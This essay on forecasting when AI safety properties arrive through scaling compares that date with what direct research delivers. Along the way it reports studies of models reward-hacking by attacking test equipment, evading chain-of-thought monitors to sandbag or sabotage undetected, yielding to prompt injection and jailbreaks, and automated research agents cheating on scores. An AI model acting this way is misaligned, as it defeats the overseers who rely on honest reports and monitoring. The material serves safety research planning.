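A broader comparison, however, found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine companies. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable. These rates are for single attempts, so they are not comparable with Astra's figure.

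Attackers improve as well. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) found that more capable attackers could still trick models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. Canale's survey of earlier work includes a similar result for adversarial training, where attacks gained more from extra computation than defences did.

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Canale's survey includes an older finding that more capable agents often did this more. OpenAI tested for something similar with very hard computer-security problems. The model had to break into a target and retrieve hidden text, but the testers had put a second copy in the surrounding test equipment, where it was easier to reach. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4% of runs. Astra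 never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI cautions that a zero rate for this one kind of shortcut is limited evidence about others.

One safety property, how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, got worse. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another AI system can read it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring works less well on Astra than on Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes commit sabotage undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as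 calling the decrease "substantial". OpenAI notes that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

The default date depends on why monitorability declined. If models get better at controlling their chains of thought simply because they get more capable, scale will keep reducing monitorability. If the cause is a particular design choice, a developer could reverse that choice. Astra uses a new technique, recurrent depth, which generally means running the same layers of a network several times before producing each piece of text. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports OpenAI's claim that the technique has little or nothing to do with the decline, but doubts it. Two models are too few to decide between the explanations.

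### Size or safety training

Astra differs from Sol in training as well as capability, so none of these comparisons isolates scale. OpenAI credits much of the improvement to safety work. It trained Astra against an automated attacker to resist prompt injection, and it penalised cheating on other tasks before running the security test. The improvements are real, but they are weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had only made the model larger.

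A cleaner test keeps the model the same size and changes the training. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models built from the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B. Further training with a method from the company Cogito made the base model more robust to attacks, while training it to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 made it much less robust. Models with the same base often differed more in safety than models from different developers. *aiXamine* also found that very small models may be unable to learn complex safety behaviour, so size probably matters up to a point.

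Larger models can also seem to learn more from safety training. Canale's survey describes an experiment in which people tried to provoke harmful answers from models of several sizes. Models trained on human ratings of their answers became harder to provoke as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training did not. Later work covered by the same survey found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within families of models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

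Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not had a chat model's safety training. The correlation for TruthfulQA was still 69.7% among base models, and the one for sycophancy was −65.6%, almost the same as among chat models. These two trends therefore probably do not come from safety training. RMS calibration error, by contrast, was 11.5% worse on average in chat models than in base models, even though it hardly varied with accuracy in either group.

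Later training may be able to reverse the rise in sycophancy with model size. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen 3 models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters on medical questions and found that sycophancy fell clearly with size. The decline was weaker in Llama 3 models. In Canale's Qwen2.5 base models, sycophancy rose with size, mostly on political questions. The medical study presumably used chat versions, which would explain part of the difference, but the subject matter also differed. A change in training may also explain the reversal between Gemini generations, though *The Granularity Gap* could not confirm that there was such a change.

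The default date also reflects other people's safety work, so a new project on prompt injection should not get credit for gains that OpenAI's training would have produced anyway. But if a project already supplies the attacks that OpenAI trains against, the observed trend includes the project's effect. Extending that trend would put the default date too early and make the project look less valuable than it is.

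The table sorts the properties by how they seem to change as models grow. Where the evidence allows, it excludes the effects of safety training aimed at the property.

| Trend with scale | Property | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Avoiding common misconceptions | Correlation of 81.2% in Ren and colleagues, and fewer false answers in Canale's uncorrected models; the trend ran the other way among small models in *Lying Is Just a Phase* |
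| Improves | Moral knowledge | Correlation of 82.2% in Ren and colleagues |
| Improves | Giving answers that people prefer | Correlation of 78.7% in Ren and colleagues |
| Worsens | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | Correlations between −81% and −88% in Ren and colleagues |
| Flat | Calibration, measured by RMS error | Correlation with accuracy of only 20.1% in Ren and colleagues |
| Flat | Safe stated dispositions | Risky answers stay between 37% and 48% in Canale's uncorrected models |
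| Flat | Resistance to prompt injection | Weak correlation in Dziemian and colleagues; the large gain in Astra followed targeted training |
| Disputed | Resistance to jailbreaks | Weak negative correlations in Ren and colleagues; improves with size in some safety-trained models |
| Disputed | Avoiding sycophancy | Worsens in base models, but improves with size in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* |
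| Disputed | Avoiding reward hacking | Worse in more capable agents in older work, but better in Astra after training that penalised cheating |
| Disputed | Readable chains of thought | Worse in Astra than in Sol, for reasons that remain unclear |

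## From a scaling trend to an arrival date

When a safety property does improve with scale, its default date depends on how much more scale it needs and how fast scale is growing. Newer models may use more compute, better methods, or both, so forecasters combine the two into one measure, effective compute. The Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the compute efficiency gain, which is the factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. For example, a new method that needs only a third of the compute to reach the same ability triples effective compute when training compute stays the same.

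### The multiple still needed

Suppose the vendor of the pharmacy assistants has built three of them, each with ten times the effective compute of the one before, and their false-answer rates are 1.6%, 0.8% and 0.4%. Every tenfold increase has halved the rate. The target of 0.1% is two more halvings away, so the vendor needs about 100 times the effective compute of its latest assistant. We call this multiple M. With messier data, a planner would fit a straight line to the logarithm of the false-answer rate against the logarithm of effective compute, and extend it to the target rate to find M.

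If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years it has grown by g^t. Setting g^t equal to M gives:

Years until the target = ln M / ln g.

The wait depends on the logarithm of M, so a moderate error in M changes it little. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, doubling M adds only three months to the wait. The slope of the fitted line matters more. If each tenfold increase in compute removed a third of the false answers instead of half, M would be about 2,600, and the wait would rise from 1.7 years to 2.9.

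### How fast effective compute grows

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. A hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years at 5× a year, and between 2.6 and 3.3 years across the interval. Shorter records are much less useful. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated growth of 4.4× a year from notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, with an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. Across that interval, a hundredfold increase takes anywhere from under two years to more than eleven.

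Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, which is a reduction of roughly 3× to 4× a year. One of them, about 3× a year, comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025) and is based on the falling price of running models, not the cost of training them.

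*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives a higher central estimate, 6× a year, with a range from 1× (no progress) to 50×. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. It then uses three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves capability, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. It attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. The range is wide mostly because the estimated effect of compute differs between the three generations.

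MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate here. It tracks the least training compute any model has needed so far to reach a given level of capability, so it mainly measures how fast other developers can catch up with the frontier.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute, with training compute growing 5× | Years to a hundredfold increase |
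|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 2.9 |
| 3× (*The Price of Progress*) | 15× | 1.7 |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | 30× | 1.4 |
| 10× (best guess in Epoch AI's essay) | 50× | 1.2 |
| 50× (Ho and colleagues, top of range) | 250× | 0.8 |
| 60× (MIRI, for catching up) | 300× | 0.8 |

The uncertainty grows when the planner converts the wait into the gap between the project's delivery and T0. Suppose the assistant with the 0.4% rate came out in November 2026, and hospitals take a year to adopt a new model. If effective compute grows 15× a year, T0 is July 2029, as in the original pharmacy example, and a project that delivers in January 2028 is 18 months ahead. At 30× a year the gap is about 14 months, and with no algorithmic progress it is about 32. Combining the low ends of the ranges for compute and algorithms gives 38 months, and combining the high ends gives 8. At an attributable risk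 of 2% a year, the project could therefore be worth between 1.3 and 6.3 percentage points. Both extremes are unlikely, since each requires two estimates to be wrong in the same direction.

A planner should average the waits, not the growth rates. If algorithmic progress is equally likely to be 2× or 50× a year, the waits are 2.0 and 0.8 years, which average 1.4 years. Using the average growth rate of 26× would give a wait of just under one year.

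All these rates describe progress in general ability, and a safety property may improve more slowly. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that most of the measured gain may come from better data, much of it aimed at tasks developers want their models to do well. Data chosen to improve coding probably does little for questions about drug interactions. If nobody is choosing data to improve the safety property, 2.9 years is a more cautious estimate than 1.4.

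### Using a capability index as the clock

Companies often keep their training compute secret, so a planner can fit the safety property against a capability index instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method of Ho and colleagues to a growing set of benchmarks. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 126 at its release in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, and GPT-5 scored 150.

Suppose we expect the false-answer rate to reach its target when a model scores 20 points above today's best, about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A line from the first of those models in Epoch AI's table to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, rises by nearly 15 points a year. At either rate, a 20-point gain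 takes about 1.4 years.

This matches the answer for a hundredfold increase in effective compute at 30× a year, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks. On the estimates of Ho and colleagues, 20 ECI points are worth about a 150-fold increase in effective compute, which takes 1.5 years at 30× a year. But their 6× for algorithms comes from the same capability scores, so the two estimates were bound to agree roughly. The conversion from points to compute, which a planner using the index can skip, is also very uncertain. Depending on the Llama generation, 20 points could be worth anything from about 70 to 1,100 times the compute.

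The planner still has to choose a rate of improvement. Among models without reasoning, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, so a 20-point gain would take 3.3 years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures of capability. The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Its trend may have stayed steady because developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, although the older data cover only about a year. A safety property that developers neglect could also improve at the slower rate.

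Frontier scores also measure the best model available, while T0 depends on the models people use. Google's low-cost Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, scored 145 on the ECI, about the same as the best model nearly sixteen months earlier. If the pharmacies use a model like this, their default date is more than a year later than the date projected from the frontier trend.

### Robust image recognition as a hard case

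Adversarial robustness means giving the right answer even when someone has altered the input to cause a mistake. Researchers have studied it for years on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Image classifiers get almost all of the unaltered pictures right. The standard test uses a set of automated attacks called AutoAttack, which can change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Changes this small are usually hard to see. Before 2024, the best classifier got only 71% of the attacked pictures right.

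Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether more scale would solve the problem. The usual defence, adversarial training on correctly labelled attacked pictures, requires about nine times as much computation per training step. The team trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality, and fitted a curve to the results. Their best model, with settings chosen using the curve, reached 74% accuracy after a little over 10^21 arithmetic operations. People would get about 90%, and extrapolating the curve implies that a classifier would need roughly 10^30 operations to match them. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years.

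M is therefore about a billion. With compute growing 5× a year, a billionfold increase takes 12.9 years, which puts human-level robustness in 2037. Adding general algorithmic progress of 3× or 6× a year shortens the wait to 7.7 or 6.1 years. But adversarial training may not improve that quickly. Bartoldson and colleagues chose settings that matched the previous best result with 20% less compute. If researchers found one such saving every year, the wait would still be 11.3 years.

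The arrival date depends even more on the starting point. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, a factor of 2,000 short of 10^30. At 5× a year, a run of the required size becomes possible in 2030. But nobody is going to spend the world's largest training budget on recognising tiny images. The frontier run is the right starting point for a property that companies get as a by-product of building their main models, but if the property needs training of its own, the planner should start from what someone has actually spent on it.

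Even the figure of 10^30 deserves little confidence as a forecast. It is nine orders of magnitude beyond the best model, and it assumes an unlimited supply of artificial pictures as good as real ones. With one of the better existing picture generators, the main version of the curve never reaches, at any amount of compute, the loss that perfect pictures would give at 10^25 operations. The curve also levels off at around 90%, almost exactly at the target, so a small error in the fit can move the date by decades or mean that the target is never reached.

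The ceiling is partly due to flaws in the test. Three members of the research team, along with GPT-4, tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best model. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had left no clear picture of the original object, and some now looked like something else. Without these pictures, the model's score rises from 74% to 79% and the estimate for people rises from 90% to 96%. The human figure is also rough, because three colleagues are a small sample and the attacks were designed to fool the network, not people.

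*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) also concluded that extra compute helps adversarial training less than ordinary training, though its team overlaps with that of Bartoldson and colleagues. It noted that the best score had risen from 44% to 71% in about six years. A straight line at that pace would take the 2024 model to 90% in under four years, much sooner than the scaling curve allows, but it would ignore the flattening that both teams found. The scaling curve cannot be used to set a date, but it is good evidence that making adversarial training bigger is a slow route to robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and architectures, and direct research could gain years there.

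### Plateaus and reversals

A plateau is hard to see in advance. In an invented example, a score now stands at 74%, and the gap between the score and its ceiling shrinks by 37% with every tenfold increase in compute. If the ceiling is 90%, reaching 85% takes about 340 times today's compute, and reaching 89% takes about a million times. If the ceiling is 88%, reaching 85% takes about 2,200 times today's compute, and the score never reaches 89%. After the first tenfold increase, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point, so a planner could easily pick the wrong curve.

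Reversals can also make the default date look too late, as happened with truthfulness. Canale recommends reporting the slope between each pair of neighbouring model sizes alongside the overall fit. If those slopes shrink or change sign, a single line is unlikely to give a reliable date.

### Targets and tests

Very high reliability takes much longer than the first improvements suggest. In the pharmacy example, reducing the false-answer rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would require about 2,100 times more effective compute, which would take another 2.8 years if effective compute grows 15× a year. This estimate assumes that the last errors respond to scale as well as the earlier ones did, but they may respond less because scale removes the easiest kinds of failure first.

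The test may also be too small or too flawed to show that a model has reached the target. A model has to answer about 3,000 questions without a mistake before a planner can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%, but TruthfulQA has only 817 questions. If 1% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will appear to make mistakes 1% of the time.

Benchmark scores also rise unevenly. In the model used by Ho and colleagues, a score follows an S-shaped curve. It rises quickly when a model's ability is close to the difficulty of the test and barely changes when the test is far too hard or far too easy. A safety test that every current model fails can therefore seem out of reach shortly before scores start to rise quickly. They warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A test that every model passes may just be easy, and replacing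 it with a harder one would make the default date later.

### Attackers who improve

Resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injection depends on the attacker as well as the model. If better attacks multiply the effective compute needed for a given level of safety by r each year, the formula becomes:

Years until the target = ln M / (ln g − ln r).

With M at 100 and g at 15, the wait is 1.7 years if attacks do not improve and 4.2 years if r is 5. If r is 15 or more, the target is never reached. Nobody seems to have measured r for current assistants, but Kurakin and colleagues' finding that stronger attackers could trick apparently robust models suggests that it is above 1.

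Many tests hide this problem by using the same attacks on every model. Canale points out that a fixed attacker may find a shrinking share of a stronger model's weaknesses, which makes the trend look better than it is. The preprint proposes also testing each model with an attacker that scales with it. The difference between the two trends shows how much of the apparent progress comes from keeping the attacker fixed.

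### If scaling slows down

The growth rates may not last. Training costs rise about 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI, so a hundredfold increase in compute at the current pace would make a training run about 36 times as expensive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the leading labs' compute has grown faster than the world's total supply. Once they use most of that supply, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5× a year. If training compute slowed to that rate, a hundredfold increase would take 5.0 years from compute alone, or 2.3 years if better algorithms contributed another 3× a year.

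There was little sign of this by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. A dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year, so Anthropic's total compute is probably growing roughly 6× a year and OpenAI's 4.5×. But some of that compute serves customers, and spending can keep rising while a company holds back its largest training runs.

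The training pauses of 2026 delay the default date, T0, less than a lasting slowdown would, provided growth returned to its old rate afterwards. A three-month pause delays T0 by about three months. If safety researchers keep working through the pause, T1 does not change, so the gap between the two dates grows by the same amount.

A lasting slowdown could also reduce algorithmic progress. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements work like this, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from training larger models, and that part will shrink when model growth slows. If compute growth fell to 2.5× a year and algorithmic progress fell from 3× to 2× as a result, the hundredfold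 increase would take 2.9 years instead of 1.7.

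## How much earlier direct research delivers the property

The default date is one end of the gap. To find the other end, T1, a planner has to estimate how much sooner the research gets systems to the target. They can base this estimate on the strength of the new method, the pace of research, or how often other people make the same discovery independently.

### Converting a better method into years

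Some projects produce a method that developers can apply to an existing model, such as extra training on carefully chosen answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposed a common unit for the benefit of such methods, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). This is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement from the method. A researcher tests a model trained with compute C, with and without the method, and estimates the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to match the score achieved with it. The CEG is C′/C.

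Call the CEG k. If a model without the method needs M times today's effective compute to reach the target, a model with the method needs only M/k. With effective compute growing by a factor of g each year:

Years saved = ln k / ln g.

A tenfold compute-equivalent gain (CEG) brings the property forward by 0.85 years if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The figure is 1.4 years at fivefold growth and 0.68 years at thirtyfold growth, because scaling delivers the same gain sooner when compute grows faster. Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. At fifteenfold growth, CEGs of 5 and 20 bring the property forward by 7 and 13 months, though most of these methods aimed to make models more capable, not safer.

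To deliver its property eighteen months early at that growth rate, the pharmacy project would need a CEG of about 58. Every tenfold increase in compute halves the vendor's false-answer rate, so for a CEG that large, the method would have to cut the rate by about 70% at once.

The saving cannot exceed the time left. A method with a CEG of 1,000 would save 2.6 years according to the formula, but the vendor's assistant is only 1.7 years from the target. If the team needs four months to develop the method, the method can save at most 1.4 years.

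The planner also has to measure the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on the safety property itself. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and ratings, had an estimated CEG above 3,900 at following instructions and above 130 on TruthfulQA, but no gain on many other language tests.

A very large CEG can also mean that more compute does little for the property. OpenAI's WebGPT gave GPT-3 a web browser and, in one version, picked the best of several answers. On TruthfulQA, a small model gained more from this than from 220 times as much training compute, which is equivalent to two years of progress if compute grows fifteenfold a year. But early models often became less truthful as they got larger, so almost any working fix would have had an enormous CEG, a problem Davidson and colleagues warn about. If scale never delivers the property, both the CEG and the gap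 given by the formula are infinite. The planner then needs a default date from another source, such as a rival team.

The CEG can change with model size too. Asking a model to reason step by step helps large models more than small ones, and other methods may help less as models grow. The gap depends on the gain near the target level. If a method is equivalent to ten times the compute in today's small models but only three times near the target, it saves five months instead of ten.

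A new method should get credit only for what it adds to the methods already in use. Davidson and colleagues describe a technique in which a second model rates candidate answers to mathematics problems, with a CEG above 26. A later improvement, which rates each step of the reasoning, had a CEG of about 8 compared with an earlier version of the technique. The improvement's developers should get credit for the 8, or about nine months. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that gains shrink as developers combine more methods for the same task, so multiplying separately measured CEGs will probably overstate the total.

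### Speeding up a whole field

A grant programme or a shared testing tool can help many researchers work faster, though it may not produce any particular method. In the interview *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, the economist imagines a reform that makes science progress 10% faster. After ten years, science is about a year ahead of where it would have been.

For a single discovery, the lead is slightly shorter. Work that would have taken ten years at the old pace takes 10/1.1, or 9.1 years, so the discovery arrives eleven months early. In general, if the work would have taken W years and the pace rises by a fraction s:

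Years saved = W × s / (1 + s).

The time saved depends on how much research remains. If a property is only two years of research away, a 10% faster pace brings it forward by about two months.

Adding 10% more researchers usually speeds a field up by less than 10%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work and some stages have to wait for earlier ones. If the pace rises with the square root of the number of researchers, 10% more people make it 4.9% faster, and a discovery that would have taken ten years arrives between five and six months early. The square root is only an illustration, but a planner who divides the field's output by its headcount will probably overestimate what one more person adds.

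This calculation also assumes that research was going to deliver the property. If scale will deliver it in three years and researchers would have needed ten, speeding up the research by 10% doesn't change the date.

### Whether someone else would have found it

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025), which quotes an essay by Brian Potter, mentions a 1922 list of 150 discoveries that more than one person made independently, and a 1961 list of 261. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* cites surveys in which two or more teams independently invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. If safety research works the same way, many projects bring their results forward by only a few months.

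Lists of famous simultaneous discoveries cannot show how often a discovery had only one discoverer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that counted more systematically. In a survey of 1,947 academics in 1966, 1.2% said another team had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%. Among protein structures submitted to a shared database between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% involved more than one team. Disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful US patent applications.

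If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. Clancy's example of such a delay is the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

Important ideas attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. At a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within twenty years is 12%. Clancy concludes that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. A funder who backs a safety problem that everyone already recognises should therefore expect to bring the property forward by fewer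 years than one who backs a neglected problem.

The table shows how this affects the expected gap for a project that delivers its property today. It assumes that another team's success would have reached users just as quickly, and counts at most ten years of the gap.

| Yearly chance that another team succeeds | Expected gap if scale delivers in 1.5 years | Expected gap if scale does not deliver within ten years |
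|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.5 years | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 1.4 years | 6.2 years |
| 50% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |

Rival teams have little effect on how much earlier a project delivers a property if scale will soon deliver it anyway, unless those teams are very likely to succeed. They have a much larger effect for properties that scale does not improve, where a planner who ignored them might credit the project with the full ten years.

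Clancy's rates come from ordinary science and patents, where a project often takes years. AI researchers can test many ideas within weeks, so the yearly rates for well-known AI failures are probably higher.

### When companies fix the problem themselves

Without a given safety project, scale would seldom be the only source of progress, because companies also work on safety. If AI systems become commercially important long before they become catastrophically dangerous, companies will encounter many safety failures in ordinary products and work on them for their own reasons. Researchers who worry mainly about catastrophe should then look for the failures that companies will not fix. If AI becomes dangerous soon after it becomes useful, companies will have less time and fewer warnings, and outside research will matter more.

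Companies have the strongest incentive to fix faults that customers notice. A pharmacist may catch an assistant recommending ten times the right dose and complain, but if the assistant slightly understates a side effect for years, nobody may trace the harm back to it. Training a model to please its users can also hide a fault without removing it, which is a criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback. And a vendor may patch a thousand individual errors in one product without learning anything that helps with the next product.

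Other researchers also respond to visible problems. According to the interview with Clancy, almost nobody studied diseases like COVID-19 before the pandemic, but afterwards about one in twenty scientific papers was related to COVID. A surge of research does not guarantee a quick solution, however. The COVID vaccines drew on decades of earlier research, and AIDS took a long time to bring under control despite a similar surge in funding. A planner who expects a future scandal to attract researchers should therefore allow for the time they will need to solve the problem.

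The default date is the earliest date at which any of these routes delivers the property. Suppose each route has a constant chance of delivering it, at a rate of 0.5 a year for scale, 0.3 for a company's own safety team, and 0.2 for AI systems doing research. The combined rate is 1.0 a year, so the average wait is one year, compared with two years for scale alone. Adding the rates assumes that the routes are independent, but faster AI progress would probably speed up all of them.

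### When AI systems do the research later

*Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, a forum post, responds to the common argument that work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) adds little now because aligned AI systems can do it later if alignment succeeds. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The post replies that the same reasoning should discount alignment research, since OpenAI's alignment team and, in part, Anthropic plan to hand alignment work to AI systems, arguably including its hardest parts.

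The discount depends on two claims that the post presents as plausible. First, companies can align models fairly easily on tasks people can check, and will do so anyway to make the models useful. Second, models that only make predictions and do not act as agents could help align AI on tasks people cannot check, with little risk of taking over. If both are true, AI systems could make a lot of current alignment work obsolete.

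The post also lists three reasons for people to do some of the work now:

- They need practice to recognise good alignment research and to produce examples for training the AI researchers.
- Working on the problem shows how hard it is, and so whether companies should avoid deploying some kinds of AI at all.
- If each generation of AI helps align the next, mistakes in the human contribution at the start could carry through the whole sequence.

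According to the post, several of these reasons also apply to work on s-risks. The post's view is that alignment research is probably still more likely to make a difference, but that people exaggerate how much more. One person replied that they already discount alignment research "for exactly this reason".

The consistency argument seems right, but it does not imply the same discount for every project. Two of the three reasons concern whether AI systems will do the research well, so they affect how likely those systems are to deliver the property, and when. A planner should discount a project most if AI systems could take it over soon and people could easily check the result.

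### An experiment with automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI systems can already do such work. The task was to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and tried again.

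The agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five safety tests at once. The team banned training data from stronger models to stop the agents from copying a better model. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, and kept one safety test hidden from the agents.

For all ten failures, the leading method improved the result on the hidden test. The methods that the team selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The size of the improvement varied. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. When the team reran the sycophancy experiment to see which parts of the set-up mattered, the complete version closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

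Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Together they covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

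The agents also cost only about $4 an hour each in model fees, compared with $150 for the human researchers. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the GPUs. For a failure that good tests already cover, the default date may therefore depend mostly on when somebody decides to spend the money. If the pharmacy vendor would have used such agents and reached its target six months after the project did, the project brought the target forward by six months instead of eighteen.

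The agents still relied on earlier human research. Giving them a person's idea to start from did not improve their results, but agents with and without such an idea had read the same literature. Removing the literature review lowered the sycophancy result from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each version ran only once. Nearly all the sycophancy methods built on the same 2023 study. Papers people write now may therefore help AI agents do research later, and a planner who assumes AI will do the work in 2028 should ask how well it would do without those papers.

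In a smaller experiment with a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model than Sonnet. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising for the same audit used for the final score.

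*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. These, too, are failures that researchers already know how to test for.

Chen and colleagues similarly note that agents need an existing score to improve, and that some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, which makes each trial slow and expensive. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the team notes that more determined cheating could be harder to catch.

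*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people cannot easily supervise. Even if the AI systems doing this research don't try to sabotage it, their results could look convincing and contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developer would then wrongly believe that the next model was aligned, and a planner who relied on AI systems to deliver the property by a default date would reach that date without it.

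The discount for future AI help should therefore be large for a problem that a vendor can test cheaply, such as false answers about drug interactions, and much smaller for finding a hidden tendency that no test yet detects.

### From a paper to the systems people use

Since T1 and T0 both refer to systems in use, the gap depends on whether a new method takes longer to reach hospitals than a new model. If both take a year, the two delays cancel. But if hospitals update their models every six months and vendors take two years to adopt a method from an outside team, the project loses eighteen months of its lead.

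In the interview, Clancy says that his report on the returns to science assumes research takes twenty years to become technology, and that the technology takes longer to spread around the world. AI safety methods should spread faster, because a developer can build one into its next model and reach every customer at once. Cost can still slow adoption. Davidson and colleagues found that extra training usually costs less than 1% of the original training. But generating and rating 100 candidate answers makes each final answer about 200 times as expensive, and few vendors would pay that for routine questions.

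Adoption is usually partial, so the planner should weight the gap. Let w1 be the share of use that has the property at a given time with the research, and w0 the share without it. Then:

Weighted gap = ∫ (w1 − w0) dt.

Suppose vendors that handle 40% of pharmacy questions adopt the project's method in January 2028, while the rest wait until the default date in July 2029. The weighted gap is 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6 years. At an attributable risk of 2% a year, the project then prevents 1.2 percentage points of risk instead of about 3. The answer is the same if a single vendor handles all the questions and has a 40% chance of adopting the method.

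A slow rollout can also greatly reduce the lead. If the method spreads steadily from no pharmacies to all of them over two years from January 2028, w1 adds up to one year by January 2030. Without the project, new models with the property would spread over the six months from July 2029, and w0 would add up to 0.25 years. The weighted gap is 0.75 years, half of the original eighteen-month lead.

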